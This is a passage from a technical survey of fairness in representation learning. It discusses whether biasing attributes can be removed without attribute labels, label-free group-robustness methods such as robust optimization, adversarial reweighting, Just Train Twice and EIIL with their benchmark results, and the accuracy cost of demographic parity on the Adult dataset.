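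Achille and Soatto also demonstrated selective forgetting on photographs of celebrities. They trained one network to predict 40 attributes of each face, and another to generate pictures from the first network's representation. As they reduced the information available to the first network, the backgrounds and hairstyles in the generated pictures changed, but the person's hair color and expression stayed the same, and so did their sex, because it was one of the 40 attributes.

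These limits are loose for noisy data. Achille and Soatto's analysis includes a residual term of up to H(y|x), the uncertainty about y that remains once x is known. They usually ignore this term, which is reasonable when a photograph makes its label obvious but less so for census records, from which ordinary models predict income with only about 85% accuracy.

### Identical data with opposite answers

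The lower bound on I(e;z) does not by itself imply that attribute labels are necessary, because a method could still remove an unfair feature and accept lower accuracy if it could identify that feature. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and targets alone are not enough to identify it.

The data are pooled from several environments, meaning sources or circumstances with different statistics, such as two hospitals. The goal is to keep the features that directly cause the target y, because their relationship with y should stay the same when other parts of the system change, and to discard the other features as spurious. In the example, the input x consists of two features, x₁ and x₂. Each feature and y can be 0 or 1, and y takes each value half of the time.

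| Which features equal y | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both x₁ and x₂ | 0.6375 |
| Only x₁ | 0.1125 |
| Only x₂ | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.0375 |

Two different processes produce this table. In process A, a coin toss sets x₁, and y copies x₁ 75% of the time. Then x₂ copies y 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The environments are the same size, so x₂ matches y 85% of the time overall. Both features match y with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, and the other three entries follow in the same way. Here x₁ causes y, and a method should discard x₂.

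In process B, the coin toss sets x₂, and y copies it 85% of the time. Then x₁ copies y 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, or 75% overall. The probability that x₁ and x₂ both match y is 0.85 × 0.75, which is again 0.6375. The whole table is the same, but now x₂ is the cause and a method should discard x₁.

A label-free method receives only the pooled records, so it behaves identically in the two cases and must be wrong in at least one. More records would only make the estimates of the same four probabilities more precise. Knowing which environment each record came from would distinguish the two processes. In process A, x₁ matches y at the same rate in both environments while the rate for x₂ changes, and in process B it is the other way round.

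Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the example to other distributions. Suppose that pooled data have invariant features x_v, which cause y, and spurious features x_s, which do not. There is always another process that generates the same distribution of x and y, but whose invariant features include some of the original spurious ones. In the simplest case the proof swaps the two sets, using the fact that one can factor a joint probability in any order:

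P(x_v,x_s,y) = P(x_s) · P(y|x_s) · P(x_v|y,x_s)

The formula, read from left to right, describes a procedure for generating the data. The procedure draws x_s first, then y given x_s, then x_v given both. At each step, a random number between 0 and 1 selects a value with the required probability. In this process, x_s causes y.

### The digit experiment

Lin and colleagues tested the example with images of handwritten digits, using the digit's shape as x₁ and its color as x₂. In one dataset the target depended on shape, as in process A, and in the other it depended on color, as in process B. In each test set, the spurious feature matched the target only 10% of the time, so any model that relied on it would do badly.

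The label-free methods were EIIL, which infers environments from an ordinary model's behavior, and LfF, which gives extra weight to examples that a simple model gets wrong. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) received the true environments.

| Method | Environments supplied | Test accuracy, color spurious | Test accuracy, shape spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true cause alone | – | 72.1% | 85.0% |
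| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL scored 67.2% when color was spurious and 17.8% when shape was. A model that used shape in both tests would get close to these scores, at about 75% and 10%. Ordinary training and LfF did well only when color was the cause. IRM did well on both tests.

Training accuracy did not show that EIIL would fail on the second dataset. EIIL's accuracy was 72.5% on the first dataset and 74.0% on the second, while ordinary training reached about 86% on both. A developer who tried EIIL only on the first dataset could easily conclude that it had learned to recognize spurious features in general.

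### Disentanglement, causes and unfairness

Lin and colleagues compare their theorem to an earlier result about disentanglement, the attempt to give each underlying factor of the data its own part of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that disentanglement from inputs alone is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data.

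Suppose, for example, that two independent factors, u and v, each follow a standard bell curve, and that u sets the size of an object in a picture while v sets its brightness. Now define a = (u+v)/√2 and b = (u−v)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and together they determine the picture just as well. But changing a alone alters both size and brightness. The pictures alone give no basis for choosing u and v over a and b. The theorem shows that such alternatives exist for any number of independent factors above one, and not only for bell curves. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even an infinite supply of inputs would not help.

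Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method. They did not find a way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. However, they caution that real data may have structure that methods with the right assumptions could exploit, so the theorem does not rule out success in practice.

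Removing biasing attributes closely resembles disentanglement, but the methods considered here receive targets and disentanglement methods do not. The disentanglement theorem also assumes independent factors, and sex, education and working hours are not independent in census data. Locatello and colleagues expected the theorem to extend to dependent factors but did not prove it. Lin and colleagues' theorem is more relevant because it includes the target y and allows features to depend on each other.

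The two theorems concern which factors generated a picture and which feature caused an outcome. These are questions of fact that further evidence could answer, and neither theorem covers unfairness. Jaiswal and colleagues describe attributes such as race and gender as undesired "due to external reasons". If an employer deliberately pays women less, sex is a direct cause of income, so a method that keeps direct causes would keep it. Someone who knew the complete causal structure of the labor market would still have to make the legal or moral judgement about which attributes to exclude.

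Causal knowledge can still narrow the set of possible processes. The swap in Lin and colleagues' proof may produce a process in which a person's income determines their sex, and anyone who knows what the columns mean would reject it. But this knowledge comes from outside the data, and ruling out absurd processes does not identify which features are unfair.

### When the conditions fail

The argument for attribute labels is strongest when z correlates with y in the training data. If 30 out of 100 men and 30 out of 100 women have a high income, I(y;z) is zero, so the minimum is also zero. Even with equal base rates, the attribute may still help predict y when combined with another feature.

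Suppose a firm hires all men under 40 and all women over 40 and rejects everyone else, and that the four groups are equally large. Half of the men and half of the women are hired, so sex alone doesn't help predict the outcome. Neither does age alone, but together they determine it. An encoder can combine them into a single number, e, that records the hiring decision. This e is sufficient and independent of sex, and ideal compression would find it without labels. But changing only an applicant's sex would reverse the prediction. A representation can therefore be statistically invariant to an attribute even though the encoder uses that attribute to compute it. A method that could only select columns, not combine them, would have to keep the sex column.

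When outcomes are uncertain, equal base rates do not guarantee that compression will remove an attribute. Suppose every woman has a 30% chance of a high income, while half of the men have a 10% chance and the other half 50%, depending on their occupation. Both groups have a base rate of 30%, so I(y;z) is zero and sex is a nuisance by Achille and Soatto's definition. But every sufficient representation must separate people with a 30% chance from those with a 10% or 50% chance, and therefore reveals sex completely.

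The minimum also requires that z affect y only through what x records. Imagine that x contains nothing but hours worked, that men and women work the same hours, and that the employer pays men more. Income correlates with sex, but x contains no information about sex, so neither does e. There is nothing to remove. In intermediate cases the minimum falls by at most the amount that z adds to x:

I(e;z) ≥ I(y;z) − I(y;z|x)

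On Adult, the condition holds automatically if x includes the sex column, because z then adds nothing to x. Deleting the column weakens the condition only somewhat, because proxies remain. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) also drops the relationship column, because two of its values predict sex almost perfectly, but other columns still connect sex to income. In the dependency network that Le Quy and colleagues fitted to the data, education has direct links to both sex and income, and among highly educated people with high incomes, men outnumber women by at least five to one.

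Lin and colleagues' theorem instead requires that the method receive only x and y. The missing information need not be a new measurement. The Adult dataset already records everyone's sex, so a label-free method lacks only the instruction to remove that column and any proxies for it. In photographs, the attribute is not a separate entry in x, and somebody usually has to record it.

Environment labels also add information beyond x and y, but they help only if the environments differ in ways that expose the spurious attributes. If x₂ in process A matched y 85% of the time in both environments, comparing the environments would not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) states more generally that recovering the invariant features is statistically impossible when the environments are not diverse enough. Its main criterion requires that some difference between environments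 expose every spurious component. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds the condition that spurious predictors cannot compensate exactly for an omitted invariant predictor.

Even with suitable environments, more than one set of features can be invariant. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), adding features to the direct causes of y leaves the set invariant, provided none of the added features is an effect of y. The direct causes are then only the smallest invariant set, and identifying them requires two separate conditions on the environments. Fairness is harder still because discrimination may be the same in every environment. If employers in every region underpaid women to the same extent, sex would predict income equally well everywhere, and comparing regions would give no reason to discard it.

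The theorem also applies only to methods that make no assumption favoring one feature over another. A method that assumes models learn the biased feature first, or that the biased feature is the stronger predictor, can succeed even when the data alone are not enough. In the two-feature example, a method that always discards the feature that matches y more often removes x₂, which is correct for process A and wrong for process B.

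Another experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much depends on this. They generated artificial data with a stable feature, which matched the target at a fixed rate, and a spurious feature, which matched it at a rate that changed over time. They compared EIIL with ordinary training on test sets in which the spurious feature matched the target at various rates.

| Stable feature matches y | Spurious feature matches y, training average | Ordinary training, mean test accuracy | EIIL, mean test accuracy |
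|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 68.7% | 50.8% |
| 90% | 95% | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| 80% | 85% | 59.7% | 64.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 55.9% | 68.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 52.9% | 70.1% |

EIIL helped in all four settings where the spurious feature was a stronger predictor than the stable feature in training, and its advantage grew with the gap between them. It did harm where the two were equally strong or the stable feature was stronger. On Adult, sex is a fairly weak predictor of income, so assuming that the unfair feature dominates would need some justification there.

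At the opposite extreme, z may determine y completely. Zhao and colleagues give the example z = y, which would hold if every man in the data had a high income and every woman a low one. Removing all information about sex would then remove all information about income. Attribute labels would make this removal possible, but the representation would be useless for predicting income.

If a legitimate feature determines y, a model that has this feature leaves no uncertainty about y in any environment. Adding a spurious feature then changes nothing, so comparing environments cannot show that the spurious feature is present. Lin and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, and consider the assumption mild because real outcomes nearly always involve some noise.

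## The case for protecting groups without attribute labels

Without attribute labels, a method cannot tell which predictive feature to remove, but protecting a group may not require removing anything. Some researchers instead leave the representation unchanged and limit how badly a model can perform for any group of people. Their argument starts from the fact that attribute labels are often missing. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti et al., 2020) points out that American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, religion or sex, except to test compliance with fair-lending rules. Even a developer with full records of race and sex has no labels for groups that nobody thought to list, such as people with an unusual accent.

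A developer can still find unlabeled groups through the model's errors. If a speech recognizer makes many mistakes on an accent, training can concentrate on those mistakes even if no one labeled the speakers' accents. The correlations that make an attribute hard to remove also become useful, because if postal code and income together reveal a person's race, they help to locate a racial group for which the model does badly. Because this approach removes no information from the model, the model may improve for the worst-served group without getting worse for anyone else.

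### A limit on the worst loss

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. A large group contributes more to this average than a small one, so a model can do well on average while failing the small group. The alternative is to minimize the loss of whichever group g has the highest:

minimize, over all models, max_g E[ℓ | g]

Researchers usually report the result as worst-group accuracy. In most benchmarks, a group is a combination of an attribute value and a target value, so high-earning women and low-earning women count as separate groups.

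This aim replaces invariance. A perfect predictor of income on Adult has zero loss for both women and men, so it meets the aim completely, even though it violates demographic parity and its representation still contains information about sex. Good worst-group accuracy therefore does not contradict the claim by Jaiswal and colleagues, which is about removal. It does challenge the practical conclusion that fairness requires attribute labels when the harm is prediction error. If employers underpaid women and a model predicts those low incomes accurately, measuring its loss will not detect the underpayment.

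The formula also still refers to groups. A method that does not know them needs an assumption to take the place of the labels.

### Robust optimization over all large groups

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) assumed only that no group is smaller than some share α of the data. Their method, distributionally robust optimization, trains a model to minimize its loss on the worst of many reweighted versions of the data.

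Suppose that α is 20%. One reweighting singles out a group of exactly this size by giving its members a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight of 0. The average squared distance of these weights from 1 is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. Hashimoto and colleagues allow every reweighting for which this average is at most

r = (1/α − 1)²

which is 16 when α is 20%. The reweighting that singles out the group is therefore among those allowed, and the group's loss cannot exceed the worst loss over all of them. By reducing that worst loss, training limits the loss of every sufficiently large group, even though nobody has named any.

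Training can use an equivalent procedure that avoids trying the reweightings one by one. It sets a threshold η, ignores every example whose loss ℓ is below η, and minimizes the average of (ℓ − η)² over the rest. Squaring gives the examples with the largest losses the most influence.

The limit is close to a group's true loss when its members have similar losses. It is loose when a group that does well on average includes a few people with very large losses, because training then concentrates on those few. Mislabeled examples cause the same problem, since correct predictions for them are counted as errors. Wang and colleagues criticize such methods more generally on this basis, arguing that the "least advantaged group" may consist mainly of misclassified cases rather than any disadvantaged community.

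Hashimoto and colleagues studied services whose users leave when the service works badly for them. As members of a minority leave, their share of the training data falls, and the next model works even worse for those who remain. The researchers simulated this with two groups of equal size. Under ordinary training, the group that happened to lose a few members kept shrinking, and after 500 rounds it had almost disappeared from the data. Robust optimization kept accuracy for the minority at about 80%.

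Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocompletion on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets using one of ten systems, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would change. Robust optimization raised median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who stayed from 0.70 to 0.85. Results for the Standard American English tweets declined slightly.

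The method suits autocompletion well, because bad suggestions leave a user worse off and also raise the loss. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the groups it implicitly protects may differ from those known to have suffered historical bias.

### Adversarial reweighting on Adult

Lahoti and colleagues tried to keep training from chasing outliers. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), has two networks. The learner predicts y from x. The adversary reads both x and y and gives each example i a score f_i between 0 and 1, which determines the example's weight in training:

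λ_i = 1 + n · f_i / Σ_j f_j

Here n is the number of examples. An example with a score of zero has weight 1, and one with an average score has weight 2. The adversary and the learner train in turns, with the adversary learning to raise the weighted loss and the learner learning to lower it.

The adversary has to be simple, because if it could pick out any individual, it would put its weight on mislabeled examples, as robust optimization can. A linear adversary worked best in these experiments, and it can raise the weights only of people who have some pattern of features x and outcomes y in common. Instead of using labels, the method assumes that the disadvantaged group is "computationally identifiable", meaning that a simple function of x and y can pick it out.

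To test the method on Adult, Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from the data, trained on 70% of the records and tested on the rest. They chose the settings by overall performance and used race and sex only to score the finished models. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They averaged the figures over ten runs.

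| Method | Race and sex used in training | AUC, everyone | AUC, lowest group | AUC, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Robust optimization, original tuning | No | 0.874 | 0.843 | 0.891 |
| Robust optimization, tuned for overall AUC | No | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.933 |
| Adversarial reweighting | No | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 |
| Weighting by rarity of group and outcome | Yes | 0.897 | 0.877 | 0.932 |
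| Min-Diff, which narrows gaps in error rates | Yes | 0.847 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

The results of adversarial reweighting are good evidence for the label-free view, judged by that view's own goals. The method improved the ranking for Black women, the smallest group, by almost seven points and raised overall performance. It did slightly better than a weighting scheme that used everyone's race and sex. When Lahoti and colleagues also gave the adversary race and sex, the result for the lowest group did not change.

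The gain for the lowest group was much smaller, at 1.4 points. After reweighting, the group with the lowest AUC was white men, at 0.881, compared with 0.879 under ordinary training. A method that protects whoever has the worst predictions may therefore help the group with the highest incomes. AUC within a group also doesn't measure whether the model selects men and women at similar rates. Min-Diff scored worst in the table because it is designed to narrow the gap between the sexes in false-positive rates, which it brought down to between 0.02 and 0.05 across the three datasets in the study.

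Whether adversarial reweighting helps a group seems to depend on how well the other data predict membership in that group. On Adult, a linear model could predict sex from the remaining columns and income with 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for always answering "man". On COMPAS, which uses criminal records to predict rearrest, a linear model could predict race with only 61% accuracy, and adversarial reweighting lowered the AUC of the lowest-scoring group from 0.674 to 0.658. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that noisy records of reoffending contributed. When they corrupted some of the income labels in a separate test on Adult, results for women got worse under both label-free methods, but more sharply under robust optimization.

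### Groups inferred from a biased model

A third approach uses an ordinary model's bias to find examples that a second model can learn from. If a model recognizes waterbirds by the water behind them, it will misclassify waterbirds on land, so its mistakes show where the shortcut fails.

Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of that name, does this in its simplest form:

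- Train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps.
- Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
- Train a new model on data in which each of these examples appears several times.

Training of the first model must stop early, because a large network can eventually memorize its training data, leaving no mistakes to collect. Across two image and two text tasks, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, a form of robust optimization that uses the group label of every training example to minimize the worst group's loss directly.

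Learning from Failure, the LfF of the digit experiment, trains its two models side by side. As Liu and colleagues explain, the first uses a loss that favors examples it already finds easy, which exaggerates its bias. Each example's weight in training the second model is

loss of the biased model / (loss of the biased model + loss of the second model)

Suppose the second model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. The example's weight is 0.13 if the biased model gives that answer a probability of 0.9, and 0.77 if it gives 0.1. The second model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails.

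EIIL infers environments instead of weights. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from an ordinary reference model and split the training examples into two environments in which its outputs have meanings as different as possible. Among people to whom the model gives the same score, for example, those with high incomes might go into one environment and those with low incomes into the other. A new model then has to find a representation e that satisfies

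E[y | e, environment 1] = E[y | e, environment 2]

In fairness terms, this is calibration by group, using inferred groups instead of recorded ones. It does not require e to be free of z.

Creager and colleagues proved that EIIL's split is ideal when the reference model relies only on the spurious feature. The ideal split separates examples in which this feature agrees with the target from those in which it does not. In experiments on colored digits, they found that EIIL failed when color was a weaker predictor than shape, because the reference model then learned shape. This agrees with the failure that Lin and colleagues later found.

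Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on a version of Adult in which belonging to one of four groups, defined by race and sex, predicts income in the training data. The correlation is reversed in the test data, so a model that infers people's groups and relies on them will do badly. Ordinary training scored 31.1%, adversarial reweighting 61.3% and EIIL 78.8%, all without group labels. Evidently, EIIL can stop a model from relying on race and sex even when no one specifies which columns matter. But the researchers had deliberately built a strong shortcut into the data.

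In the original Adult data, sex is a much weaker predictor, and errors don't reliably show who is disadvantaged. Women are about a third of the people in Adult, but at the accuracies Ding and colleagues found for a logistic regression, they would account for only about 16% of the mistakes. Giving extra weight to the mistakes would therefore mostly give extra weight to men. High-earning women could still benefit, because a model that associates women with low incomes probably misclassifies many of them.

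### Learned groups in recent methods

Recent work makes the inferred groups part of the model. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train a group classifier that assigns each person to one of K groups on the basis of x, together with a separate predictor h_k for each group k. If R_k(h) is the error rate of predictor h in group k, and h₀ is a single predictor trained on everyone, the aim is to satisfy two conditions:

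- R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h₀), so no group would do better with the common predictor
- R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h_j) for every other group j, so no group would do better with another group's predictor

Cai and colleagues call these conditions rationality and envy-freeness. They train the group classifier and the predictors together, using an objective that includes both how well each predictor does in its own group and how badly it does in other groups. They argue that a learned partition can capture differences between people that race and sex miss, and can therefore work as well as or better than a partition by recorded attributes.

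However, the conditions apply to the learned groups, which may not match any group the law protects. A learned group might, for example, contain people of both sexes who work irregular hours. Both conditions could hold for every learned group while women as a whole were worse off than under the common predictor. The method also assumes that people prefer the more accurate predictor, but a loan applicant whom an accurate model rejects might well prefer a less accurate one.

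*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), by Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, sorts easy and hard examples into a tree. The network first learns to predict the class. The method then splits each class into an "easy" branch, for the training examples the network classified correctly, and a "hard" branch, for the rest. The network trains again to predict the branch as well as the class, and the process can repeat. For a new picture, the branch with the highest output determines the class and indicates which kind of example the picture resembles.

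The assumption here is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple, prominent features first. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the spurious attribute matches the class, and ε the share in which the first model's prediction departs from the attribute. Among the first model's mistakes, the proportion that come from the minority, where attribute and class do not match, is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

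Garg and colleagues suppose that ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02 for the Waterbirds pictures. With those values, the minority makes up 5% of the data but 72% of the mistakes.

Their theorem assumes that ρ is above one half. In Adult, 24,341 of the 48,842 people (49.8%) are either men with high incomes or women with low ones. A first model that followed sex as closely as the theorem requires would have to predict a high income for nearly every man. No model trained for accuracy would do that, because most men are below the $50,000 threshold.

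### Results on two image benchmarks

Waterbirds, one of the standard tests for these methods, uses photographs of birds pasted onto other backgrounds. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land. In the 5,794 test pictures, bird and background are not correlated. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures, or 0.85%, show blond men.

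Garg and colleagues trained their trees on both, starting from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs. The next table compares their worst-group accuracy with that of three other methods that use no group labels. Evidential Alignment, from *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025), retrains the last layer of an ordinary model and weights each misclassified example by the model's uncertainty about it. BAM amplifies the first model's bias, then gives extra weight to its mistakes. ExMap forms groups by clustering maps of the image regions a model relied on. The last row, for comparison, is a method that trains with group labels, from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

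| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.3% | 40.3% | Garg and colleagues |
| Learning from Failure | None | 78.0% | 77.2% | Ye and colleagues |
| BAM | None | 89.1% | 80.1% | Ye and colleagues |
| Classification trees | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | Garg and colleagues |
| Evidential Alignment | None | 92.2% | 84.4% | Ye and colleagues |
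| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% | Garg and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | Garg and colleagues |
| EIIL | Validation | 87.3% | 81.3% | Garg and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | Garg and colleagues |
| Park and colleagues' method | Training | 91.2% | 91.4% | Park and colleagues |

On Waterbirds, the best methods without group labels match those that train with them. On CelebA, where the attribute is gender, they more than double the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training, but the best still trails the best method with labels by about five points.

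Differences of a few points mean little, because results for the same method vary widely between papers. Creager and colleagues reported 78.7% for EIIL on Waterbirds, not 87.3%. They reported 84.6% for Group DRO, while Park and colleagues reported 78.6%. This variation is much too small to explain the improvement over ordinary training.

The trees' branches also capture the intended groups only roughly. The hard landbird branch received 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the easy branch kept 92.3% of those on land. At these rates, 1,000 landbirds in the training proportions would put 41 landbirds on water into the hard branch, along with up to 73 on land. Landbirds on water would therefore rise from 5% of all landbirds to somewhat over a third of those in the hard branch. This helps training, but the split is not accurate enough to serve as a record of group membership.

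### Fairness from disentanglement

The methods so far do not try to separate z from the rest of the representation. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) asked whether separation might still help without attribute labels. They reused the 12,600 models from the earlier disentanglement study, whose seven datasets consist mostly of pictures of simple shapes and objects that vary in size, position and color. For each model and every pair of factors, they made one factor the target and the other the biasing attribute, then trained a classifier on 10,000 examples to predict the target from e. Neither the models nor the classifiers were given attribute labels.

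A model can be unfair even when the target is independent of the attribute, as it is in all these datasets, because the model sees only x, in which the two are mixed. Suppose that y and z are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and that x is their sum. If x is 0 or 2, x determines y. If x is 1, y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the best a model can do is give each a probability of one half. A model that draws its predictions with these probabilities predicts y = 1 for 25% of the cases with z = 0 and for 75% of those with z = 1. Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that a classifier with the correct probabilities can violate demographic parity even when y and z are independent.

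They measured unfairness as the average distance between the overall distribution of predictions and the distribution for each value of z. Unfairness reached 15 to 25% on five of the seven datasets. Models with more disentangled representations tended to be fairer on all seven datasets, by five of the six measures of disentanglement. When e stores y and z in separate places, a classifier can read y without using the part that contains z.

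That last step fails when z correlates with y. On Adult, a perfectly disentangled representation would store sex separately from schooling and hours, but sex would still help predict income, so a classifier trained for accuracy would use it too. Someone would have to identify the part that stores sex and keep the classifier from using it. Locatello and colleagues do not study dependent factors, so their result is encouraging for nuisance factors but does not apply to biasing attributes.

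The finding is also hard to use without labels, because the earlier study found no way to identify well-disentangled models without them. However, fairer representations tended to allow more accurate predictions of the factors, so this accuracy might serve as a partial substitute.

### Group labels in model selection

A similar difficulty affects the methods that protect the worst group. Just Train Twice requires a developer to choose when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies when training the second. Liu and colleagues chose both by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a smaller sample set aside for tuning, in which every example had a group label. They found these labels essential for their own method and for related ones. Using each misclassified example only once is the same as ordinary training. The method should therefore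 never do worse than ordinary training if the validation set is large enough, but this assurance depends on having the labels.

EIIL has the same weakness. Creager and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to tune every method in their experiment on toxic online comments. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0% in that experiment. They leave open how to choose a reference model in general. Overall accuracy can't replace worst-group accuracy for tuning, because EIIL's training accuracy looked normal in the digit experiment even though it learned the wrong feature.

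This weakens many methods' claims to work without labels, but not all of them. Ye and colleagues report results for BAM with two ways of choosing its settings. When they used group labels in the validation set, its worst-group accuracy was 71.2% on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 79.3% on the toxic comments. When they instead chose the settings for which accuracy differed least between the classes, which requires only y, it was 70.8% and 79.3%.

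Other methods also use no group labels at this stage. Lahoti and colleagues used overall AUC, Ye and colleagues used accuracy on the worst class, and Garg and colleagues used the lowest validation accuracy among the groups that their tree predicted. On chest X-rays grouped by race, gender and diagnosis, Evidential Alignment raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 73.6%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.9%. A method that retrained on validation examples with group labels reached 72.7% worst-group accuracy. Some of Evidential Alignment's improvement may come from balancing the two diagnoses during retraining.

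Group labels can also enter through the construction of the data. According to Garg and colleagues, the Waterbirds validation set is balanced across groups, which was possible only because its creators knew the background of every image. Evidential Alignment retrains its last layer on half of this set, so its score of 92.2% depends on that knowledge even though the method never reads a group label. Its lower score on CelebA may be closer to what a developer with unbalanced data could expect. Lahoti and colleagues also acknowledge that without demographic data, a developer cannot easily check whether any of these methods has worked.

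Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy works on these benchmarks partly because errors on a minority group can noticeably lower the accuracy of its class. This method would be much less reliable on the Adult dataset, where men make up 85% of high earners. A model could correctly identify 85% of high earners while missing every woman among them.

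## What removing the attribute costs, and the case against removal as a goal

Methods that do not change the representation can improve predictions for badly served groups, but they do not stop a model from using sex to predict income. Preventing that requires attribute labels, and developers must expect to lose some accuracy because the removed information helped to predict the target. A short proof gives a lower bound on the resulting error, but on the Adult dataset the bound is too low to explain much. Audits have also found that removal methods often leave much of the attribute information in place. There is also evidence that successful removal can make a model less fair.

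### The minimum error under demographic parity

Suppose that 30 of 100 men and 11 of 100 women have a high income, and that a model must predict a high income for equal numbers of each. If it selects 20 men and 20 women, it misses at least 10 high-earning men and wrongly selects at least 9 women. The minimum error rates are then 10% and 9%, which add up to the 19-point gap in base rates. Selecting 15 or 25 of each changes how the errors are split between the groups, but the minimum rates still add up to 19 points.

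Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no model can do better. Write π₀ and π₁ for the base rates of the two groups, s₀ and s₁ for the shares that the model selects, and err₀ and err₁ for the error rates. The proof takes three lines:

- |π₀ − s₀| ≤ err₀ and |π₁ − s₁| ≤ err₁, because a model can select more or fewer people than have the positive outcome only by making errors
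- |π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − s₀| + |s₀ − s₁| + |s₁ − π₁|, by the triangle inequality
- err₀ + err₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|, because demographic parity makes s₀ − s₁ zero

If a model satisfies demographic parity, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more. If the model only approximates parity, the minimum sum falls by the difference in selection rates. The result covers every model that satisfies parity, however it was trained, including every model that uses a fully invariant representation.

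The sum gives both groups equal weight whatever their size. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall accuracy can stay high while a minority has a large error rate. One of their results favors invariance. If the best prediction rules for the two groups are similar, an invariant representation helps keep the groups' error rates close.

### Why the minimum has little effect on Adult

In the Adult dataset, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women have a high income, a gap of 19.5 percentage points. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 19.5%.

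Ordinary models already make more errors than that. The logistic regression that Ding and colleagues tested was wrong for 7% of women and about 19% of men, which add up to 26%. Any model with 85% accuracy also has a total above the minimum. Even if all its errors concerned men, who make up 67% of the data, the error rate for men would be 0.15/0.67, or 22%. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) reached 85.0% accuracy on Adult with the removal method they tested in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*.

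The bound excludes only models far more accurate than these. A model could satisfy parity by classifying every man correctly and wrongly selecting 19.5% of women. Because women are a third of the data, its overall accuracy would be about 94%. The small losses that Jaiswal and colleagues measured on Adult are therefore consistent with the theorem.

The bound measures the accuracy lost relative to perfect prediction, but a developer needs to know the loss relative to an ordinary model. That loss depends on how many people have uncertain outcomes. Changing a prediction from high to low for someone with a 55% chance of a high income adds 0.1 expected errors, while the same change for someone with a 95% chance adds 0.9. If many cases are borderline, changing those predictions first moves the model towards parity with few added errors.

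A method can also lose more accuracy than it has to. Chevalley and colleagues generated artificial data in which y and z were coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and gave the encoder three features: y plus noise, 2y + 2z plus noise, and z plus noise. At the strongest setting, a probe for z did no better than guessing, but accuracy on y was only 54.2%. They attribute the loss to a strong correlation between y and z, but in their equations the two are independent, so the base rates are equal and the minimum loss is zero. The first feature alone predicts y with 69% accuracy and contains no information about z.

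### Historical labels that are themselves biased

These calculations assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes a set of CVs split evenly between managers and non-managers, but with too few women among the managers because of existing social biases. A model trained on these CVs may learn to favor men.

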